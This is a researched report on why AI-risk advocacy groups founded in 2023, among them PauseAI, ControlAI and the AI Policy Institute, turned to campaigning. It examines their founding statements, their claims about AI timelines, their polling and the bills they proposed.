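# Stated motives of AI-risk advocacy groups founded in 2023

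## The groups that formed in 2023 and how to read their reasons

In 2023 at least eight new organisations began pressing governments to halt or regulate the most powerful AI systems. Most of their founders feared that such systems could cause a catastrophe, in the worst case human extinction. Before 2023, people with this fear had mostly gone into research, either on policy or on the technical problem of *alignment*, which means making an AI system reliably pursue what its developers or users intend. The new groups instead wrote press releases, commissioned polls, drafted bills and protested outside company offices.

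Three explanations for that turn fit the year's events about equally well. The founders may have thought that dangerous AI was close, that voters and politicians had at last become willing to listen, or that technical research might not make AI safe in time. The distinction matters because different events would weaken each reason. A campaign based on a predicted date loses credibility if the date passes without incident, but one that depends on public attention can survive wrong forecasts as long as people keep caring. A breakthrough in alignment would undermine the case based on the failure of research and leave the other two intact.

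The best evidence of a group's stated motives is its *founding statement*, a text from around the time of the launch in which the group or its founder explains why the group should exist. Most of these texts are short, and all are partisan.

### From ChatGPT to Bletchley

OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022. Meaker (2023) reported in *Safety First* that Joep Meindertsma, a Dutchman who had followed AI for a couple of years, grew alarmed at the technology's sudden growth. He went on to found PauseAI. Matsakis (2023) reported in *The new think tanks influencing AI policy in Washington* that AI had become one of the hottest topics in Congress.

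OpenAI released a stronger model, GPT-4, in March 2023. That month the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, published an open letter asking AI companies to stop developing systems more powerful than GPT-4 for six months. Max Tegmark, a co-founder of the institute, organised the letter. PauseAI (2023) reported over 27,000 signatures by 23 May, and The Guardian (2023) reported more than 30,000 by September. Signatories included Elon Musk and Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak. The companies did not pause, and Tegmark told The Guardian that he had not expected the letter to stop them. He saw their executives as locked in a "race to the bottom".

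The new groups took up the letter's demand for a *pause* or *moratorium*, by which they came to mean a government-enforced halt to training AI systems more powerful than a set limit. *Go Mobilize Lessons from GM Protests for Pausing AI*, a forum study of protest tactics, named the Campaign for AI Safety and PauseAI as two groups that wanted such a moratorium on training systems more powerful than GPT-4. The study also described that year's protests as the first public ones against catastrophic risks from AI.

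At the end of May the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. As *What open letters have been written about AI safety?* sets out, the heads of all the major AI companies signed it, along with well-known researchers such as Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, whereas Musk was the only AI company leader to sign the pause letter, which, unlike the statement, called for a restriction. Campaigners who started after May could therefore quote the companies' leaders on the danger while demanding things those leaders had never endorsed, as ControlAI did in October. The AI Policy Institute put a close paraphrase of the statement to American voters in July, and 70% agreed with it.

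The year's last large event was the AI Safety Summit, which the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, hosted at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November. PauseAI had called for an international summit in May, though nothing suggests that Sunak was responding to that call. Connor Leahy, head of the AI safety company Conjecture and one of about a hundred guests, warned beforehand that powerful technology companies were trying to "capture" the meeting (Stacey and Milmo, 2023, *AI summit could lead to 'a race to disaster', expert fears*). Sunak said afterwards that its achievements would "tip the balance in favor of humanity" (Kinnard, 2023, *Sunak says agreements at UK summit tip the balance*). *Optimists, doomers and securo-pragmatists*, from Oxford's Blavatnik School of Government, credited the summit with moving the world forward on AI safety.

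Bletchley was the new groups' first shared target. In its October newsletter, the Campaign for AI Safety (2023) told members about PauseAI's international protests on 21 October and the next one, at Bletchley. It also mentioned its own small run of billboards in London and ControlAI's larger campaign there.

### Who they were

The table runs in rough order of appearance. Where founders left the month vague, it gives the latest one that fits.

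| Group | Founded | Country | Founder | Legal form or self-description | Central demand | First public text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Campaign for AI Safety | By April 2023 | Australia | Nik Samoylov | Campaign with paid members | Moratorium on large-scale AI capabilities research, by treaty | Post on the forum LessWrong asking for volunteers |
| PauseAI | April or May 2023 | Netherlands | Joep Meindertsma | Group of volunteers | Pause imposed by governments, by way of an international summit | Press release for a protest in Brussels, 23 May 2023 |
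| Center for AI Safety Action Fund | 2023 | United States | Center for AI Safety | 501(c)(4) nonprofit | Federal and state policies against large-scale AI risks | Tax filing for 2023 |
| AI Policy Institute (AIPI) | August 2023 | United States | Daniel Colson | Think tank that also advocates | Slower development and federal regulation | Press release with a poll, shortly before 11 August 2023 |
| Center for AI Policy | August 2023 | United States | Thomas Larsen | Advocacy organisation | Federal authority to license advanced AI and shut it down in an emergency | Launch post, 28 August 2023 |
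| ControlAI | October 2023 | United Kingdom | Andrea Miotti | Private company limited by guarantee | Global cap on the computing power used to train AI | Press release with a poll, 25 October 2023 |
| Americans for Responsible Innovation | By October 2023 | United States | Eric Gastfriend and Brad Carson | Nonprofit | Rules for present harms, national security and emerging risks | Launch announcement, 6 March 2024 |
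| StakeOut.AI | By November 2023 | United States | Peter Park, Harry Luk and a third co-founder | Nonprofit | AI laws won through grassroots pressure | Scorecard of policy proposals for the Bletchley summit |

Samoylov, who ran a market research company, wrote *Campaign for AI Safety* when the campaign consisted of himself and his wife. The post must predate 28 April 2023, because *Student competition for drafting a treaty on moratorium of large-scale AI capabilities* (2023) described the Campaign that day as an Australian organisation already running a student contest. The Campaign stayed tiny, and the Campaign for AI Safety (2023) reported a bank balance of 37.33 Australian dollars at the end of June.

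The month of PauseAI's founding is uncertain. PauseAI's *About Us* says the group was founded in Utrecht in May 2023, but press coverage of the Brussels protest on 23 May described it as a month old. In 2023 PauseAI called itself a group of volunteers with no affiliation to any company or organisation, so there may have been no legal founding that could be dated.

AIPI announced its launch in *Poll Shows Overwhelming Concern About Risks From AI as New Institute Launches*, a release that calls Colson the founder in one paragraph and a co-founder in another. The release also gives the share of voters who thought AI could accidentally cause a catastrophe as 83% at the top and 86% further down. The Center for AI Policy is most safely dated to August, based on its launch post, *Introducing the Center for AI Policy (& we're hiring!)* (Larsen, 2023). Longterm Wiki's machine-compiled entry, *Center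 for AI Policy*, has the group working with Congress from June, but the entry is labeled "unverifiable".

ControlAI was active by 18 October 2023, the first day of the survey reported in its *Poll Reveals British Voters Overwhelmingly Favour Regulation* (2023). It grew out of Conjecture, Leahy's company. Transformer's *A brief guide to the groups protesting over AI* calls it an offshoot of Conjecture, and a policy paper that ControlAI published on 31 October, Miotti and Wasil's *Taking control* (2023), supports this by listing both organisations as Miotti's affiliations. The legal form in the table comes from a later page, ControlAI's *About Us*, which also lists an American arm with 501(c)(4) status. US nonprofits with this status may make lobbying their main activity, which ordinary charities may not.

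The other three groups matter less for a study of reasons. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, the lobbying arm of the nonprofit behind the extinction statement, had two employees in 2023 and was still arranging its tax status and funding, according to Cause IQ's *Center for AI Safety Action Fund*. *Podcast interview series featuring Dr. Peter Park* records that StakeOut.AI dissolved in late February 2024. Americans for Responsible Innovation is a borderline case. In October 2023, Matsakis found that it already had a co-founder, a job listing and plans to become a major player. But Carson and Gastfriend (2024) announced it publicly only in March 2024, in *Announcing Americans for Responsible Innovation*, and a statement from 2024 is weak evidence about motives in 2023.

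Two other groups are excluded because they were not founded in 2023. Sam Kirchner and Guido Reichstadter founded Stop AI, which blocks the doors of AI companies, in 2024. The Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch group that works through the press, dates from 2021, and its launch post mentioned expanding in the second quarter of 2022. Australians for AI Safety did appear in July 2023, but as a letter and a website. *Australians call for AI safety to be taken seriously* (2023) explains that an existing organisation, Good Ancestors Policy, coordinated the wider effort.

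The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), which began publishing in September 2023, is excluded for a different reason. *Introducing the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy* offered decision-makers research and briefings, with no single demand and no appeal to the public. The label "think tank" is not enough to exclude a group. AIPI used it too, but its announced plans to "both gauge and shape public opinion" and pressure lawmakers to act are campaigning.

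### Three reasons, defined

*Short timelines* is the belief that AI able to match or surpass people at most work will arrive within a few years. Someone can fear AI without holding this belief, for example by thinking that *superintelligence*, AI that far surpasses people, would probably kill everyone but expecting it in 2070. Nearly every group in the table thought AI could be catastrophic, so a warning that doesn't describe the danger as near does not distinguish one group's case from another's.

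*Public receptiveness* is a new willingness among voters, journalists or lawmakers to hear and act on warnings about AI. The willingness must be new, because a belief that the public has always favoured caution doesn't explain why a campaigner started in 2023. Agreement in a poll is also weaker than willingness to act. Political scientists distinguish voters' position on an issue from its *salience*, which is how much it matters to them compared with other issues. AIPI acknowledged this gap in its launch release, reporting that 72% of voters preferred to slow AI down but that the issue was less salient than others.

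*Technical pessimism* is the belief that research on making AI safe will fail or succeed too late. *Disillusionment* is narrower and applies only to people who once worked on such research, or relied on it, and gave up on it, so a newcomer can be a pessimist without being disillusioned. A career change does not prove disillusionment, because people leave a field for many reasons, including a belief that the work is in good hands. For example, the Center for AI Policy (2023) introduced Larsen that October as a former technical AI safety researcher, but that description alone does not establish disillusionment.

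The definitions of technical pessimism and short timelines overlap. "Alignment needs twenty years and we have five" counts as both, because it is pessimistic only if timelines are short. Distrust of AI companies is a separate belief, though people often hold it alongside technical pessimism. ControlAI campaigned against *responsible scaling policies*, in which a company promises to add safeguards, or stop, when its models reach stated levels of danger. Someone could expect alignment research to succeed and still doubt that a company racing its competitors would wait for the results.

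A founding statement usually contains more than one of these reasons. A *main reason* is one without which the document's case for policy work would fail, and any other is a *supporting reason*. In the invented sentence "AI will outstrip us within three years, so only an immediate law can still help," the three-year forecast is a main reason because without it nothing explains why the law must be immediate. In another invented sentence, "Nobody should build a machine that nobody can control, and most voters agree," the voters' agreement is a supporting reason because the argument is equally strong without it.

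The space a reason takes up is a poor guide to its place in the argument. A founder might spend a page on poll results and one line on the claim that the conclusion needs. A document can also have two main reasons, as when the writer argues that a law is urgent because AI is near, and worth attempting now because Congress is listening. If two reasons are each enough alone, neither is main by the definition, because removing just one leaves the case standing, so the case doesn't depend on either in particular.

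The points above concern only the founder's written arguments. The founder may have written them for reasons that the paper leaves out.

### Launch posts, press releases and later memories

The reasons founders gave reflect the audience they were addressing. Larsen's launch post appeared on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has long worried about AI. The post advertised two jobs and asked for donations. Many of its readers already accepted the danger, so Larsen had little need to argue for it and good reason to stress what other organisations were not doing. Press releases go to journalists, who want a number or a comparison. PauseAI compared AI to an aeroplane that half its engineers thought had a 10% chance of crashing. In an interview, the reporter chooses the questions and keeps only part of the answers.

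Writers are often least guarded in the comments under a forum post. In his appeal, Samoylov asked for enormous investment in alignment research and hoped that people would "figure things out in time". He sounded more hopeful there than he was. When commenters urged caution, he replied more bluntly that he had a "firm opinion" that alignment would not be solved any time soon, and that he wanted progress on new capabilities shut down indefinitely.

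A group's silence on a subject therefore proves little. A press release about a poll will not discuss the state of alignment research, whatever its author thinks of it. Wording also changed quickly. In August, a hiring notice from the Center for AI Policy described the group's current focus as building "stop button for AI" capacity in the US government. By October, the same sentence described building capacity "to safeguard AI development". Both notices contained much the same legislative proposals. The milder phrase may reflect a new audience, advice from Washington or a real change of mind, but the notices do not show which.

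"About us" pages are a poorer guide to founding motives, because organisations rewrite them as they change. PauseAI's page calls the Brussels protest its first public action, but its own list of protests includes two earlier ones, at Google DeepMind in London on 19 May and at OpenAI in San Francisco on 20 May. Its demand has also hardened. In May 2023 PauseAI wanted a pause "until we are sufficiently prepared"; the later page calls for one until developers can prove that frontier AI is safe and it stays under democratic control. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund now lists American leadership in AI first among its aims, which is weak evidence of its motives in 2023, the year of the extinction statement.

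ControlAI is the clearest example of a group whose account changed over time. In October 2023, Miotti and Wasil attributed an estimate of a 10–25% chance of a "civilization-scale catastrophe" to Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic. ControlAI's later account, *Campaign to prevent an international endorsement of further scaling*, says that all the major AI labs admitted to a 10–25% chance of the end of humanity. Its heading dates the campaign to November and December, although much of what it describes happened before or during the summit at the start of November. The 2023 paper has also changed. The preprint server's record shows a revision in September 2025 and lists the work as Miotti (2023), *Taking control*, without Wasil, whom the original credited with an equal contribution.

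This report therefore gives more weight to texts from 2023 than to later recollections. Where the two conflict, it follows the 2023 text, and where a text has changed, it uses the earliest version. Later pages are still useful for facts that nobody had a motive to alter, such as ControlAI's legal form, and for matters the 2023 texts don't cover.

A drawback of the rule is that people sometimes speak more freely about their motives once a campaign is over. A founder may later admit to a calculation that no launch post would have contained. Such an admission is worth considering, especially when it reflects badly on the founder, but it doesn't change what the founder argued in 2023.

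## Dangerous AI was near: PauseAI and the call for a moratorium

Joep Meindertsma says he thought about AI safety for about seven years before he acted on it. He first became worried when he read *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book on what could happen if machines became far more intelligent than people. He recalled in a 2024 Clearer Thinking podcast interview, *Should we pause AI development until we're sure we can do it*, that he had assumed none of this would happen in his lifetime and that it was "somebody else's problem to fix". GPT-3 and then GPT-4 changed his mind. Around GPT-4's release he began to believe that the catastrophe could come "pretty soon", and for about two months he cried every few days. He compared this to the grief that follows the diagnosis of a dangerous disease.

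If that memory is accurate, his view of the danger had hardly changed, but he now expected it sooner, and within a couple of months he had gone from reading to campaigning. This is better evidence that urgency motivated him than any remark about extinction, because he had feared extinction for years without founding anything. However, he was recalling this about a year later, and other things changed that spring. The pause letter appeared in the same month as GPT-4, and according to Fortune's *Pause AI and Stop AI* (2026), the letter inspired the group's name.

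His statements at the time match his later recollection, though. In June 2023, *Could AI lead us to extinction?* (Khatsenkova, 2023) quoted him as seeing "a real chance that in the next couple of months" someone would invent a superintelligent machine. He said this was reason enough to stop focusing on his "database thing" and give the new movement everything he had. He took a break from running Ontola, a Dutch software company, but by April 2024 Clearer Thinking again introduced him as Ontola's chief executive.

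Meindertsma also said that alignment research was lagging behind the growth of AI's abilities, which is a form of technical pessimism. But his background was in databases, not alignment research, and he described running out of time rather than losing faith in alignment researchers. In the 2024 interview, he gave another motive that had little to do with forecasts. He thought people deny the danger partly because they see nothing they can do about it, and he wanted PauseAI to give them something to do.

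### Seven people in Brussels

Meindertsma remembered seven people at the protest on 23 May 2023, held where Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, was due to speak. He had told a journalist beforehand that it would probably be the first anti-AI protest in the world, and the group talked with the journalist about AI safety for half an hour. The resulting Politico article called them a "rag-tag group", which he considered fair. Khatsenkova put the group's membership at nearly 300 by mid-June.

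PauseAI chose Microsoft's building because Microsoft had invested $13 billion in OpenAI and was racing Google and Anthropic to build the strongest systems. The group also wanted governments to impose a pause because of this race. In its press release, it argued that no company would give up its competitive position voluntarily, so governments had to make all of them stop. It reasoned that no country wanted to pause first either, so governments needed a summit to act together. The pause would give them time to write laws, work on alignment and let society adjust.

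None of those steps includes a date, and they would still hold if superintelligence were thirty years off, since companies and countries would still be racing. The urgency in the release comes from a separate passage about the speed of recent progress. That passage is much milder than what Meindertsma told Euronews three weeks later.

### Greg Colbourn's appeal

The most alarmed version of the argument that spring came from outside PauseAI. At the start of May 2023, Greg Colbourn posted a long appeal on the Effective Altruism Forum for a global moratorium on AGI (AI that matches people across most intellectual tasks). Colbourn was close to the advocacy groups' founders, though his post was not a founding statement for any group. He thanked Nik Samoylov of the Campaign for AI Safety and Peter Park, later of StakeOut.AI, for commenting on the draft, and he urged readers to donate to advocacy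 groups such as Samoylov's. He was liquidating a significant share of his assets for the cause and asked others to join him.

He considered GPT-4 roughly human-level at language and thought models that also handled images, video and robots would arrive very soon. He also thought the existing design would probably scale to AGI, so he described AGI as "basically here".

He then argued that nothing would slow the next step. Google and Microsoft were each worth one to two trillion dollars, and $10 billion would buy about a hundred times the computing power used for GPT-4. If companies ran out of internet text, they could record speech through phone microphones. Programmers were already adding planning software and plugins to language models, which turned them from systems that answer questions into agents that pursue goals.

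The key step in Colbourn's argument was a feedback loop. People working with the next model would build its successor within weeks. That successor would produce another in days, and the one after that would take hours, with machines by then directing all the work. Alignment research, which he thought was already years behind, could not catch up at that speed. He put the chance that AGI would end in doom at between 50% and nearly 100%.

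He concluded from this that people might have only "a matter of months" to get control of the technology. He asked for a worldwide ban on training models larger than GPT-4, possibly a retreat to the level of GPT-3, and strict limits on computing power until AI was "100% aligned". He said governments should treat AI chips like uranium. He also wanted the UN Security Council involved and more than 100 million people calling for the ban.

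The feedback loop is the weakest part of this argument. One commenter pointed out that a company's being able to pay for the next generation of AI does not mean that generation will set off an explosion of progress. The commenter also said that hardware improvements had slowed, and doubted that recordings of phone calls would do much to improve a model's coding. Colbourn replied that the burden of proof should fall on those willing to gamble on systems a hundred times larger. He may have been right, but that is a different argument, and he would not have needed it if he had shown that AGI was months away.

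Colbourn's title also mentioned growing public awareness, along with the new era of risk. He welcomed the pause letter and an article in *Time* by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early theorist of AI risk, who had called for shutting down AI development. While Colbourn was drafting the appeal, Geoffrey Hinton announced that he had left Google to warn about AI, and senior British MPs called for a summit. All this made him more hopeful that a moratorium was achievable. He thought one was needed because time was short. He wrote that people just starting out in alignment should consider switching to advocacy, because without a pause there "just isn't time to spin up a career in Alignment". Few texts from 2023 connect short timelines so directly to the move from research into campaigning.

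### Three claims about time

Campaigners who call dangerous AI "near" can mean three different things. They may be forecasting that AGI will arrive by some near date, which is what "short timelines" means. They may mean that AI has progressed faster than experts predicted, which can be true even if AGI is decades away. Or they may be arguing that even a slight chance of AGI arriving very early justifies acting now, which someone can accept while expecting AGI in 2050.

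In 2023 people often mixed these claims together, sometimes in a single paragraph. Later texts by PauseAI and its allies help to separate them. Otto Barten, who directs the Existential Risk Observatory, and Meindertsma set out the case for a pause at length in a mid-2023 article. Colbourn restated his argument in *Timelines are short, p(doom) is high* (October 2023) and again in *AI Risk timelines* (2026). PauseAI's page on urgency, *Why we might have superintelligence sooner than most think*, must date from 2024, after the group's founding, because it treats Claude 3 as Anthropic's latest model and AGI in 2024 as an open possibility.

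| Text | Date | What it contains about timing | Kind of claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colbourn's forum appeal | May 2023 | AGI "basically here", perhaps months left to act | Forecast |
| PauseAI, Brussels press release | May 2023 | GPT-4 passed entrance exams 27 years ahead of an estimate | Surprise |
| Meindertsma, quoted by Khatsenkova | June 2023 | A "real chance" of superintelligence within a couple of months | Small chance |
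| Barten and Meindertsma | Mid-2023 | AI "may be getting close to human level already" | Tentative forecast, no date |
| Colbourn | October 2023 | OpenAI's belief that superintelligence "could arrive this decade" | Forecast |
| PauseAI, urgency page | 2024 | Forecasts wrong by a factor of ten; AGI possibly months away | Surprise and small chance |
| Meindertsma on Clearer Thinking | April 2024 | Over 1% chance of dangerous AI from the next training run | Small chance |
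| Colbourn | January 2026 | 10% chance of AGI that year | Small chance |

Only Colbourn made an outright forecast of AGI within months. Meindertsma spoke to Euronews of "a real chance", which a hurried reader would probably mistake for a forecast. On another occasion he said there was "a chance that we are facing extinction in a short frame of time", which also states a possibility rather than a prediction.

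Barten and Meindertsma did not need to give a date because they thought the danger began at human-level AI, which might already be close. They argued that such an AI could do AI research, as people do, and could therefore improve itself until it became a superintelligence that nobody could stop. People usually learn by trial and error, they wrote, but the first trial of an uncontrolled superintelligence could be the last. They wanted governments, starting with the United States and Britain, to prohibit any model likely to exceed GPT-4 and to allow further development only after a decisive solution to alignment.

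A commenter objected to their comparison of humanity to an amateur playing the chess champion Magnus Carlsen. The commenter argued that a weak player can beat a strong chess program that starts without its queen, and that humanity would start with most of the pieces. This objection concerns how dangerous superintelligence would be, not how soon it might come.

PauseAI's evidence that AI progress has outpaced forecasts is uneven. Its press release cited a 2020 estimate that AI would pass university entrance exams by 2050, a goal that GPT-4 reached in March 2023. By the group's own account, GPT-4 could not yet hack effectively, though it thought this skill might be only "a few innovations away". On its urgency page, PauseAI reported that users of Metaculus, a forecasting site, had moved their prediction for a weak form of AGI from 2057 to 2026 in about three years. That shift is striking, but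 the group then said that weak AGI already existed, even though by its own count GPT-4 had definitely met only two of the four criteria. GPT-4 had not passed a Turing test or finished the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*. PauseAI also compared researchers' forecast of an AI-written *New York Times* bestseller with an AI-written book that had won a contest in China, which is a much easier achievement.

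The page's conclusion does not depend on these stretched claims, because it is only that nobody could rule out dangerous AI arriving soon. PauseAI's threshold was an AI better at AI research than Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist. Such an AI might improve itself over weeks, or possibly minutes, and no one knew when it would come. The group cited Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who gave a 15% chance of AGI in 2024, and asked readers to act on "the small chance that we could be months away".

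Meindertsma explained the reasoning most fully on Clearer Thinking. He argued that society has to stop before a dangerous model exists, but nobody can tell in advance which abilities a new model will have, so society must decide how much risk to accept. It could stop at the median date in experts' forecasts, at the date by which a tenth of them expect dangerous AI, or as soon as the chance of dangerous AI reaches 1%. He thought the next training run already carried more than a 1% chance. He added that a pause, unlike superhuman AI, can be undone.

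A rough calculation shows why such a low number could move Meindertsma. If the next training run has a 1% chance of producing superhuman AI, and superhuman AI has a 10% chance of ending humanity, the figure in PauseAI's press release, then the run has a one-in-a-thousand chance of killing all eight billion people alive. That is eight million expected deaths. The inputs are guesses, and Meindertsma was speaking of "dangerous level" AI, which may not mean superhuman AI. But even if the estimate is ten times too high, the run would still cause 800,000 expected deaths.

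This argument provides no obvious starting point for a pause. In 2015, somebody could have put a small probability on disaster and demanded a pause then. Meindertsma agreed that one shouldn't pause too early, since AI is also useful, but he gave no reason for drawing the line at 1% rather than 0.1% or 5%. He wanted the pause to last until AI was provably safe, but admitted that he didn't know how to define provably safe AI or whether anyone could build it.

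To explain why the moment had come in 2023, he needed some sign that the chance had recently risen, and he pointed to how fast researchers' estimates had fallen since GPT-3. An undated PauseAI flyer argued similarly, answering the objection that powerful AI was a long way off by noting that five years earlier nobody had expected anything like GPT-4 by 2023. But experts whose forecasts about exams were decades too late may have overcorrected, and their new dates could be too early. Past surprises are a good reason to widen the range of possible dates, but it is less clear whether they should also move the middle of the range closer.

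### The fear of crying wolf

In mid-2023, some people who shared the fear of extinction thought the warnings had become too strong. One of them worried on the Effective Altruism Forum that the campaign to raise awareness had been "too successful too soon". This writer leaned towards thinking that AI capable of causing extinction was 15 to 40 years away, and noticed that colleagues outside the field were getting the impression from the news that it was imminent.

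In the scenario, it is 2028, and AI has brought large benefits along with the more ordinary harms that its other critics had warned about, but it has not caused human extinction. The politicians who staked their reputations on the danger look silly, much as *The Limits to Growth*, the 1972 book about resource limits, came to look. Then the truly dangerous period begins, and campaigners have to persuade the same people again.

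This advice was about how to talk, and it did not dispute the case for acting early. The writer accepted that even a small chance of AGI within ten years was worth working against, and thought the early publicity might be necessary. The writer advised campaigners to say openly that nobody knew the date, that it was quite likely more than a decade off, and that the work had to start anyway because it would take so long. The writer also advised them not to antagonise researchers who worked on AI's present harms, because those researchers would probably look right in five years. The recommended message was close to the small-chance argument, stated more calmly, and would have ruled out Meindertsma's "next couple of months".

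The replies mostly discussed what the world would look like in the meantime. One commenter argued that even if transformative AI were 20 or 30 years away, AI would still be doing impressive things in 2033, so few people would conclude that the warnings had been foolish. The original writer called this a strong counter-argument. Another commenter expected AI to keep feeling strange and troubling as it spread into daily life, even if research stagnated, and mentioned a chatbot that had apparently contributed to a suicide.

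A third commenter disagreed with both, arguing that people would enjoy AI's benefits and see little of the harm that campaigners had predicted, so impressive progress would make the warnings less believable. If the public did turn against AI, the commenter expected it to be over jobs and misinformation, and the resulting rules might do nothing about the worst risks. This seems the more realistic account of how politics works, at least for people who campaign on extinction alone, and it gives them a reason not to depend on a date.

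A less friendly version came from outside the movement, in Bailey's *Don't 'Pause' A.I. Research* (2023). Bailey recalled that Bertrand Russell in 1963 put the odds at about three to one against humanity surviving the century, and that the biologist Paul Ehrlich predicted hundreds of millions of deaths from famine in the 1970s. He concluded that people are terrible at foresight, "especially apocalyptic foresight". This has some force against a confident forecast like Colbourn's, but much less against the argument from a small chance, which also assumes that nobody can predict these things. A false alarm about nuclear war also does not show that the risk was imaginary.

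### How the claims had fared by late 2026

Colbourn's prediction of a "matter of months" was wrong. Companies have trained several generations of models beyond GPT-4, and none set off the sequence of weeks, days and hours that he described. Superintelligence also did not arrive within the couple of months that Meindertsma feared, although he had claimed only that it might.

Yet the larger error of recent years was underestimating AI progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. Superforecasters, who have an excellent record of predicting world events, underestimated progress the most, along with the general public. AI experts did better but still underestimated it, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Forecasts were furthest off in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey,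 more than a thousand AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI solving an open problem of the calibre of the Millennium Prize problems. In September 2026 OpenAI published an AI solution to one of the Millennium problems, and by October AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems. Todd, who expected faster progress than most, had predicted that AI would score 32% on the FrontierMath test by the end of 2026, but it had reached 94% by September.

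These forecasts date from 2024 and later, so they can't be used to judge what anyone said in 2023. They do show that AI kept advancing faster than experts expected, a pattern PauseAI pointed to in its first press release. Of the three claims, the one about AI surprising experts has held up much better than the other two.

The milder forecasts cannot be judged yet. *AI 2027*, a scenario that Kokotajlo and others published in 2025, was among the boldest recent predictions. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), Lifland and Kokotajlo, two of its creators, estimated that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace, which they later raised to 75%. At the lower rate, the leap from fully automated coding to superintelligence would fall between late 2027 and mid-2029, though they expected some further slowing. "This decade", the phrase Colbourn borrowed from OpenAI in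 October 2023, could therefore still prove right. However, Todd found no large effect on employment or economic output so far, which would be surprising if AI could already do most people's work.

Predictions that give an event a small chance are the hardest to score. Kokotajlo's 15% prediction for 2024 did not come true, but neither do most things with a 15% chance. Testing such predictions takes many of them. If somebody correctly gives AGI a 10% chance of arriving each year for ten years, it has about a 65% chance of arriving within the decade. At Meindertsma's 1% per training run, it would take about 69 runs to reach an even chance. Three years of survival is weak evidence against him, and he could keep making the argument for a long time without being proved wrong, which critics may reasonably count against it.

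Colbourn moved towards this safer position but still saw an emergency. In June 2024, *I bet Greg Colbourn 10 k€ that AI will not kill us* (Grilo, 2024) quoted him as putting AGI zero to five years away, with a 90% chance of doom if it came. By January 2026, he was arguing that campaigners should set their deadline by the year in which AGI has a 10% chance of arriving, instead of the usual 50%, and that the 10% year had come. He has also made bets on doom. If humanity survives 2027, he owes Grilo double the €10,000 stake. *Another End-of-the-World Bet* reports that he took $250 from its author, the economist Bryan Caplan, and will repay $500, adjusted for inflation, if the world has not ended by 1 January 2030. These terms are attractive to someone who believes doom is likely, so the bets are decent evidence that he meant what he wrote.

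Meindertsma, too, stopped naming months, at least in his longer interviews. In July 2025, Corporate Crime Reporter's *Joep Meindertsma on the Existential Threat Posed by Artificial Intelligence* put to him the view that AGI was unlikely any time soon. He pointed to the trend lines and said that some company would get there "at some point".

The forum writer feared in 2023 that the embarrassment would come in 2028, so it is too early to tell whether it will. Progress since 2023 has fit the view of the commenter who expected AI to keep impressing people. It is harder to tell from forecasts whether people who are impressed still listen to warnings. By the summer of 2023, the groups that worked in Washington had begun asking voters directly.

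## The public and lawmakers had become receptive: the AI Policy Institute, the Center for AI Policy and Holly Elmore

Daniel Colson's AI Policy Institute (AIPI) launched in August 2023 by announcing the results of a poll. The polling company YouGov had surveyed 1,001 American voters online for the institute from 18 to 21 July, with a margin of error of 3.3 percentage points. AIPI reported that 72% of voters preferred to slow AI development and 8% to speed it up, and that 82% did not trust technology executives to regulate AI. It also reported that 76% thought AI could eventually threaten the existence of the human race, with Republicans (78%) slightly more likely to think so than Democrats (75%). "At a time when nearly every issue is polarized," Colson said, Americans broadly agreed that policymakers should decide which path AI takes.

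AIPI expected politicians to listen because they need votes. It planned to poll often, including on proposals then coming out of Congress, such as those of Senators Chuck Schumer and Richard Blumenthal. It expected the polls to establish it as an authority on AI policy with lawmakers and journalists. They would also give lawmakers a reason to vote for slowing AI down, by showing that most of their constituents wanted this. Colson also thought that many people didn't realise the government could decide which AI experiments were worth the risk.

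Lawmakers who know what voters want may still not act on it, because a member of Congress can safely ignore a majority that votes on other issues. AIPI admitted that AI was a low priority for voters and attributed this to the technology's moderate effects so far. Its case therefore included a prediction that voters would care more as those effects grew. Most public discussion of AI was about jobs, and AIPI also wanted to draw voters' attention to catastrophe and extinction.

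The release was careless for an institute whose main product was polling, though it was right about which side was ahead. It gave two conflicting figures for the share of voters who feared an accidental catastrophe, and its comparison of 72% with 8% seems to combine answers to two different questions. AI Impacts' *US public opinion on AI, September 2023* (2023), a review of that year's surveys, lists the results as 72% against 12% on one question and 82% against 8% on another. According to the release, voters also backed a federal agency for AI by more than three to one. That was true, but the full figures in The Hill's *Majority of Americans are concerned about rapidly developing AI* were 56% in favour, 14% against and 30% unsure.

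### A bill for "this policy window"

The Center for AI Policy launched in the same month but saw a different opportunity. Larsen wrote that many organisations were developing ideas and building influence to use later, whereas the Center would draft legislation and lobby for it now. It wanted to "harness the current energy" and pass a meaningful law in "this policy window".

The term *policy window* comes from the political scientist John Kingdon, who explained it in his 1984 book *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies*. Kingdon described three largely independent streams: problems that worry people, proposals that specialists have worked out, and politics, which includes elections, changes of personnel and the national mood. A policy window is a limited period in which attention and politics make a new law possible, because an advocate can attach a ready proposal to a problem that politicians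 want to solve. It closes when news coverage shifts to other subjects, when the people in office change, or when legislators feel they have dealt with the matter. Kingdon compared advocates to surfers waiting for a big wave, because they have to be ready before a window opens.

In this model, ChatGPT and the year's warnings had drawn attention to the problem, and interest in Congress had made the politics favorable. Larsen's team was bringing a proposal that Congress could vote on. The post also mentioned building a coalition for the future, so the Center was not relying entirely on success in 2023.

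The bill would have created a federal authority to monitor the hardware used to train AI and require developers to get a licence before building the most advanced systems. The authority would also watch for catastrophic risks and report on progress to Congress and the executive branch. In a clear emergency, it could shut down frontier development. The bill would also have made developers strictly liable for extreme harms, so they would have to pay for the damage even if nobody could show they had been negligent.

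The bill was meant to build the government's ability to block unsafe AI development before that ability was needed, and did not itself impose a pause. Larsen's team believed that preventing a catastrophe would probably require governments to block such development for several years, and that no government could yet do so. A government would first have to secure the computing resources, understand the risks and be prepared to close projects down.

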